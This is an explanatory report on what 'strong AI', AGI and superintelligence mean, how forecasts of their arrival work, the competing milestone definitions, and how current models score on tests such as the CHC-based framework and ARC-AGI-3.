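# Human-level and superhuman AI: what "strong AI" means and whether its arrival can be forecast

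## The terms and the basics of forecasting

Strong AI is a machine whose general ability matches or exceeds that of humans. The term covers a wide range of possible systems, from one that could do the intellectual work of an ordinary adult to one that would outperform the best scientists in their own fields. Researchers disagree about where this range begins, how far beyond human ability it extends, and, most of all, when such machines might arrive. They have been forecasting that arrival for more than sixty years.

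As of December 2026, AI models work as agents, carrying a job through many steps with little supervision, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved famous theorems that had been open for generations. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that some prominent computer scientists think general intelligence arrived with large language models, the systems behind today's text-generating chatbots. Others think it has yet to arrive. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon. People reach such different conclusions about the same machines partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

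### Minds and abilities

The phrase "strong AI" began in philosophy, with a different meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. What he called weak AI is the view that a computer is a powerful tool for testing hypotheses about how people think. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that its program explains how people do the same. Searle had no objection to weak AI but set out to refute strong AI.

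His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people infer that he didn't, and Schank's program could make inferences of that kind. Its admirers held that the program understood the story.

Searle replied with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. In it, he is locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rulebook tells him how to match Chinese symbols with one another purely by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are a story and some questions about it, and the symbols he returns are the answers. Eventually he gets so quick,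 and the rules get so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself be enough for understanding.

Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can insist that the memorized program forms a second system in the man's head, and that this system understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to believe in the second system is that the man produces the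 right answers.

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but denies that the room understands Chinese. Even if he is entirely right, a machine could still one day do all the work of a lawyer or a chemist, and his argument doesn't help predict when. Searle also considered brains to be machines that think, and believed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

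The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the separation explicit in *The Singularity*. He believes that Searle's objection fails, but he saw no need to refute it before asking whether machines will overtake people. He defined intelligence, for his purposes, as a matter of behavior and dispositions to behave. He reasoned that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

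From here on, "strong AI" has this capability-based meaning unless it is identified as Searle's. Whether a very capable machine would be conscious is a serious but separate question.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to establish the use of "strong AI" to describe what a system can do, and he used "narrow AI" as its opposite. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, quotes an essay in which Kurzweil defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". A chess program may therefore beat every human and still be narrow, because it can do nothing else. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move even with the board in view of its cameras, and that the best chess program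 cannot find its way to city hall.

Most people in the field now say "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, where Kurzweil said "strong AI". The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried about an arms race between fully automated military economies and needed a name for the software that would run them. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be "conscious", as long as they could do work such as running a mine or planning a battle.

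Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at the time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* how it came into use separately. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at and above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he used it for the book and then more widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

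Goertzel avoided "strong AI" for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built a chess champion, and philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense. He admits that "general" is imperfect too, since every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. Researchers still dispute how general and how able a system must be to count as AGI, and Fortune (2026) described several recent attempts to measure this more rigorously.

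The idea of machines far beyond the human level is older than any of these terms. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

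The word "superintelligence" has largely replaced Good's term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. Like Gubrud, Bostrom left consciousness out of the definition. He also left open whether a superintelligence would be one computer, a network of them, or cultured brain tissue.

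Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, official use in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A federal notice about super intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. The rest of this report uses the word in Bostrom's sense.

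Chalmers treated AGI and superintelligence as successive levels of intelligence. He distinguished AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He explicitly assumed that a single measure can rank all minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this assumption because ranking a machine against a person requires choosing which kinds of task to include and how much each one counts, and other equally sensible choices would give a very different ranking. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and poor at others, and sometimes to mix brilliant insights with errors that few people would make. If they are right, strong AI may have no single arrival date to forecast. Forecasters who address this problem choose one definite milestone and forecast when AI will reach it.

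### What a forecast of arrival is

Along with his definition, Good gave a forecast, which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Chalmers, listing early forecasts, shortened this to a prediction of such a machine by 2000, which leaves out the probability. Good's wording allowed for a chance of up to almost 50% that the century would end without the machine, as it did.

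Chalmers was more careful with his own forecast. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. These are two points on a curve of probability over time. The first, a low probability by about 2040, is imprecise because "surprised" could mean 5% or 20%.

A full forecast gives a probability for every year and leaves some for "never". Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, have agreed on exactly what would count as strong AI.

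| Probability that strong AI arrives by the end of | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 20% |
| 2035 | 15% | 37% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 90% | 62% |
| 2075 | 99% | 75% |
| 2100 | over 99% | 80% |

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability of arrival by the end of year *t*. The probability of arrival during that year alone is *F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − 1). The **median** is the first year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Ruth and Omar both have a median of 2040, so a newspaper would probably report that they agree.

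They agree on little else. Omar thinks there is a 20% chance of strong AI by the end of 2030, and Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether to prepare now. Omar also gives a 20% chance that strong AI comes after 2100 or not at all, which Ruth gives almost no chance. These outer parts of the curve are called its tails, and a median does not show them. An average date would not help, because Omar has no average date as long as he gives any probability to "never".

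The tails also determine how a forecast should change as time passes. Suppose 2040 ends without strong AI, and Ruth and Omar have learned nothing else. Half the probability in each forecast was on years that have now passed, so they must double the probabilities they gave to later years. Ruth had put 40% on the decade from 2041 to 2050, so she now gives it 80%, and her median moves to the mid-2040s. Omar had put 12% on that decade, so he now gives it 24%, and his median moves to 2075. Omar's new median follows from his original forecast, although a median that moves later can look like an excuse.

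Some forecasts are also conditional. Chalmers argued that human-level AI will come "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a loss of interest, or deliberate prevention. A forecast that assumes none of these will happen should give higher probabilities than one that allows for them, so the two are not directly comparable.

If strong AI arrives in 2029, Omar's 20% will look better than Ruth's 2%, but one event can't show which of them is the better forecaster, because things with a 2% chance do happen. The usual test is **calibration**, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and it requires a long record. If Ruth has given a 2% chance to each of two hundred earlier events, about four of them should have happened. If thirty did, she is badly overconfident, and her 2% for 2030 deserves little trust. Strong AI will arrive at most once, so anyone judging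 Ruth's forecast of it has to rely on her record with other questions, usually about nearer and more ordinary events, and hope that her skill carries over.

Forecasting skill requires more than calibration. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

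That 30% is a **base rate**, the frequency with which comparable events have happened. It adds nothing as a forecast for a particular day, but it is a sensible starting point. Suppose Ruth and Omar look up other ambitious research goals and find that, in a typical year, researchers reached about one in fifty of those still outstanding. A steady 2% a year from 2027 to 2040 comes to 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. Both forecasters say 50% for 2040, which would take a steady chance of nearly 5% a year. They may well be right to go higher, but they need evidence about AI in particular to justify the difference. The size of that difference also depends on which goals they chose for comparison. A list of goals that people reached quickly would have given a higher starting figure, and they can't determine by arithmetic which list is fair.

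## Competing definitions and what each would count as arrival

Ruth and Omar could compare their forecasts because they had agreed on exactly what would count as strong AI. Real forecasters often haven't, and nobody can check a forecast date that comes without a definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things. They added that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

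### Behavior and paid work

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked whether machines can think, but he distrusted arguments about what "think" means. He wrote that if ordinary usage settled the matter, the question should be answered by a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

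Turing's imitation game has no official pass mark, but later writers took one from his prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. An interrogator can raise almost any subject, so a machine can't pass by preparing for a narrow exam. But it has to resemble a person, and a capable machine might not. A machine that could run a chemical company would still lose if its writing didn't seem human. Turing expected a successful player to put deliberate mistakes into its arithmetic.

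In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that a machine can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine without a body could not do them all. Nilsson wanted engineers to pass the test with one general system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, rather than with thousands of special-purpose machines.

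OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording is ambiguous. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones. The charter also doesn't say whether the work includes physical labor. Sarma and colleagues adopt a definition that they describe as similar, but it requires only performance at or above the human level and doesn't require autonomy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses "AGI" for AI that can take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months.

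### Intelligence as a quantity

A definition based on jobs depends on what people happen to pay for. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. They took it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wrote this as a formula:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*Υ*(*π*) is the intelligence score of an agent that follows *π*, a rule for choosing its next action given everything it has observed so far. An environment, *μ*, is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment over its lifetime, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity,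 is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose only two environments existed, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. Another agent, with expected rewards of 0.6 and 1, scores about 0.106. The second agent has the higher unweighted average but the lower score, because the formula weights simpler environments more heavily.

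Nobody can calculate the exact score, because the sum is infinite and no program can find *K* for every environment. Showing that no shorter program would do requires knowing which shorter programs ever finish running, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. The value of *K* also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that an unlucky or rigged choice of language can drastically change the ranking of agents. Someone still has to choose the weights, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about ranking minds applies even here.

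The formula is more useful for picturing intelligence than for testing whether a system has reached a given level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses it to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, where AGI and superintelligence are regions rather than points. AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that gets the highest possible score, sits at the far end. It is uncomputable, so real machines can approach it but never reach it.

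In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a Google engineer, argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from that experience. If one player reaches a given standard at chess after a hundred games and another after a hundred million, they are equally good at chess, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula also penalizes the slow learner, but only for the rewards it misses while learning.

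### Graded levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a scale. Its table, reproduced in ESSEC Metalab's *If Her Era Has Arrived, What Is Next*, has separate columns for narrow and general systems. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, the table listed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in the narrow column, but listed competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

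The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. "Skilled adults" are people with the skill in question, so a program that writes code is compared with programmers, not the general public. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Morris's "competent" level. But the median adult can't write code, so matching the median programmer is a much higher standard.

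Definitions differ even more at the top of the scale. Morris's superhuman level requires a system to beat each person individually. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They fixed the year because people with better tools are harder to beat, and people who could first build a superintelligence would be impossible to beat. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a system to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A machine slightly better than every living expert at everything would meet Morris's definition but neither of the others.

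### The milestones forecasters use

A forecast needs a criterion that someone could apply, and forecasters have written several. Two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Another comes from a panel of AI experts and forecasters, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has largely replaced the word "AGI" in its own work with narrower milestones, including Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The table gives the group's 2026 wording for Automated Coder and SAR, from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines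 Update* (2026), with the more technical conditions from 2025.

| Milestone | What must be true | Limit on cost or compute |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better than human workers. | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | For any occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better than human workers. | Cheaper than human workers |
| The panel's AGI | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. | Running cost at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor |
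| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. | 5% of the project's compute (2025 version) |
| SAR | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. | 1% of the company's compute, plus the Automated Coder condition (2025 version) |
| TED-AI | A system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US (2025 version). | Able to do any 10% of those jobs at once with half of the country's AI compute (2025 version) |

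Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Under these instructions, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the combined forecasts, however, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL by 2116.

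Neither survey milestone requires general intelligence in any one machine. A separate machine for each occupation would satisfy FAOL, even if none could do another's job. This is the route to full employment for machines that Nilsson wanted to avoid. The panel's AGI and TED-AI do require one system to cover the whole range, although they exclude physical work. HLMI seems to include it, since "every task" presumably covers plumbing, and Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reads the definition as "seemingly including robotics".

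The abbreviation HLMI also has two definitions. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a far lower bar than the one in the survey by Grace and colleagues, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the older definition to the later survey, so a reader who took the 2047 date from that passage would think researchers were predicting something much more modest than they were. Sarma and colleagues also write that FAOL requires economic deployment, although respondents were told to consider only feasibility.

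A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. In AI Futures Project's earlier work, a SAR had to match what a company's best researchers could do if they were thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. The 2025 version removed both multipliers. A forecaster who gave an earlier date for SAR under the new version might have learned something about AI, or might only have been using an easier definition.

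Automated Coder and SAR both compare using only machines with using only people. A company could prefer the machines in that comparison and still keep its whole staff, because people and machines together might do better than either alone. The layoffs that the definition describes would then not happen. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that Automated Coder had arrived, and whether AI might make development ten or a hundred times faster while one unsolved weakness kept the engineers in their jobs. Outsiders would find these questions especially hard to answer because the evidence would be inside the company.

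The Forecasting Research Institute deals with the problem by asking its panel to vote. This resembles the poll Turing thought absurd, although these voters know the subject and have written criteria. However, a footnote in the institute's report words the criterion differently, requiring a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system at the 92nd percentile would meet the main text's criterion but not the footnote's.

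### One imaginary system

An imaginary system called Scribe outperforms the leading experts in every desk job, from tax law to programming, on nearly all their tasks, at twice the cost of employing them. But it has no body, and it learns slowly. It needs months and thousands of corrected examples to pick up the unwritten office habits that a new employee learns in a week.

Scribe doesn't qualify as HLMI or FAOL because it has no body, and it is also too expensive to meet either definition. It gets a partial score on Nilsson's test, with high marks for the financial examiner's job and none for the cleaner's. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the world's valuable work is desk work, and on whether a system that needs thousands of corrections is "highly autonomous".

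Scribe meets the panel's criteria for AGI. It is well above the 90th percentile, its cost is within the limit, and the criteria allow it to fail up to a tenth of the tasks, which may be enough to allow for its trouble with learning. It would probably also count as an Automated Coder. It would very likely pass a five-minute Turing test, but an interrogator with a whole afternoon could expose its trouble with learning by teaching it an unfamiliar card game.

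Chollet would rate Scribe low because it has great skill but little ability to acquire more. Morris and colleagues don't require a body, which Scribe lacks, but they do require a general system to learn new skills, and Scribe is worse at that than an ordinary adult. Legg and Hutter's formula gives Scribe a score that nobody can calculate. Whether Scribe is a SAR depends on how much of research consists of learning from one's own experiments, which is probably a great deal.

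TED-AI is the most awkward case because Scribe fails its definition but might well pass the test meant to make that definition precise. Sarma and colleagues explain that the cognitive tasks in the definition include adapting to new situations and learning new skills, so Scribe doesn't qualify. The test, the 2025 criterion, gives Scribe three months to prepare and requires it to automate 95% of remote jobs.

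Scribe isn't far-fetched. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the two limitations of current methods he found most plausible were difficulty learning on the job and difficulty learning from little data. If those weaknesses last while other abilities improve, people using different definitions could disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived, even if they all know the same facts about the machine.

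### Whether there is one thing to define

Some critics think the problem is the concept of general intelligence itself, not just its wording. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized, and that it seems general to us only because we can't conceive of the problems we are unable to grasp. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that every finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He noted that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

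LeCun answered with a calculation. Suppose the optic nerve carries a million signals, each either on or off. A visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, is a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) arrangements, so it can carry out only a vanishingly small share of the rules. LeCun added that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

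His arithmetic is correct, but almost all of those rules are patternless. Such a rule can be stated only by listing its answer for every possible input, and nobody will ever want a machine to follow it. Legg and Hutter's formula gives these rules practically no weight because they have no short description. Hassabis is right about the generality that matters to a forecaster, which is breadth across problems people might care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection still stands, because two people can agree to ignore the patternless rules and disagree about how much weight to give tax law relative to folding laundry.

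The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical objection in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), written soon after OpenAI released its o3 model. The economist Tyler Cowen had declared o3 to be AGI, but little happened as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and immediately changed what its owners could do. They argued that no threshold of AI capability will have such sudden effects, because businesses need years or decades to reorganize around a new technology. They concluded that governments and other firms have no particular reason to act if a company announces that it has built AGI.

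History gives them some support. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They therefore separate the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people widely use it and when it measurably changes society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Even Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, think a series of large changes may be a better picture than a single step at the human level.

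The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is to choose a milestone whose effects don't depend on slow adoption. The obvious candidate is SAR, an automated AI researcher. Its first user would be the company that built it, which wouldn't have to persuade customers or retrain a profession. If the automated researchers then made better ones, AI could change a great deal before the rest of the economy had adjusted to the previous version. Dangerous abilities are similar, since a system that can design weapons is a problem even if only one group has it. Giving this answer means conceding that "AGI" is a poor name for the event to watch. The answer also depends on whether research would speed up sharply once machines did all of it or stall for lack of computing power, which is an empirical question.

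### Contracts and governments

OpenAI and Microsoft have had a large commercial stake in how AGI is defined. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, the terms gave it rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been achieved. OpenAI could therefore cut off Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had since agreed to define AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition depends on profit rather than ability, so it could include a popular product with modest abilities and exclude a brilliant AI scientist that lost money.

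In October 2025 the companies revised the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The new terms gave OpenAI less to gain from declaring AGI, but the companies' announcement didn't include the criteria the panel would use. To judge Scribe, the panel would have to choose among definitions that classify it differently.

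Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants played out a crisis over advanced AI. The participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Several AI companies avoid the term AGI in their safety rules. They instead require stricter precautions when a model shows a specific dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, whether or not anyone would call the model general.

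In September 2026, an order from the US administration made "super intelligence" the federal name for all AI. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about superintelligence now has to spell out the criteria. Otherwise, a bet on the first federal announcement of a "super intelligence" system could pay out on a routine software purchase.

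## Tests of present AI systems against the definitions

Researchers have graded real systems in much the same way as the imaginary Scribe, by choosing a definition of AGI and checking how much of it a machine meets. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts. It defines AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at them.

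### Ten abilities, ten points each

To list those abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it over a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks's team took ten broad abilities from the theory, divided each into narrower ones, and wrote sample questions. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI. The team left out physical skills and did not try to measure economic value.

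| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
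| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what recent experience has taught | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored close to full marks on anything a student could learn from books but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing new long-term memories. To test this, an examiner might ask the model for the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before, or tell it to lay out a balance sheet according to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. A new employee does this kind of thing routinely. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

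At least some of these scores must be out of date. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the results still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation. The sample task for that ability is to work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback alone, and a model released a year later is very good at a harder version of that problem.

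Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. The weights greatly affect the score. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 29 out of 30, or 97%. If memory storage made up half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32%. The total is also a poor guide to how much progress is still needed. Models gained 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but none of those points came from memory storage, which accounts for 10 of the 43 still missing.

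Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That analogy counts against adding up the points, because an engine without a fuel pump doesn't run, however good its other parts are. The researchers warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and be crippled by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

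A theory of human abilities may not fit machines. The ten abilities are groups of test scores that correlate in people. An examiner can infer from a short test that someone has a good memory because psychologists have checked that people who do well on the test also remember well elsewhere. An examiner can't assume the same of a language model, which may reproduce a long document perfectly while it is in the current conversation but retain none of it the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues use a human theory because, they say, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also test narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one can't hide a weakness in another, and they advise examiners to reword questions in case a model has seen them in training.

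The objection casts more doubt on a machine's passes than on its failures. A machine may pass by using a shortcut that no person has, such as practice on thousands of nearly identical questions. But a model that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, regardless of the theory behind the question.

### DeepMind's call for new tests

A score of 100 on this framework represents someone who has mastered every area it covers, so many graduates would score lower. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind framework that instead compares AI with actual people on the same tasks. It also has ten abilities, several of them the same, but it adds attention, social cognition, and metacognition, which is the monitoring of one's own thinking. Researchers would first test an AI on a wide range of tasks for each ability, using questions kept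 out of its training data. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, not just well-educated ones, and see where the AI falls in the distribution of human scores. The AI would get a separate position for each ability rather than one total score.

Many of the tests didn't exist yet, so DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones in the five areas with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions, which include planning and changing plans. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is its creator's account of Turn Bench, which won a prize for testing executive functions. Turn Bench includes a game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small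 Anthropic model, had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake and that it must finish what it had started, then kept building.

People fall for sunk costs too, although the five people who tried the other set of games, modeled on Pokémon battles, found them trivial. Five testers are far from a representative sample of adults. The winner also admits nobody has shown that a good score on Turn Bench correlates with good performance at real work, and finds it odd to say that language models have "cognitive abilities" at all. DeepMind's call has produced some clever tests, but the human comparison that made the framework attractive can't be made until someone collects the data.

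### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the puzzle tests Chollet began in 2019, introduced a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The games involve no language and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist. The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it finishes, so the test is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills.

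In the spring of 2026 the best models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a personal blog post, cites scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's systems.

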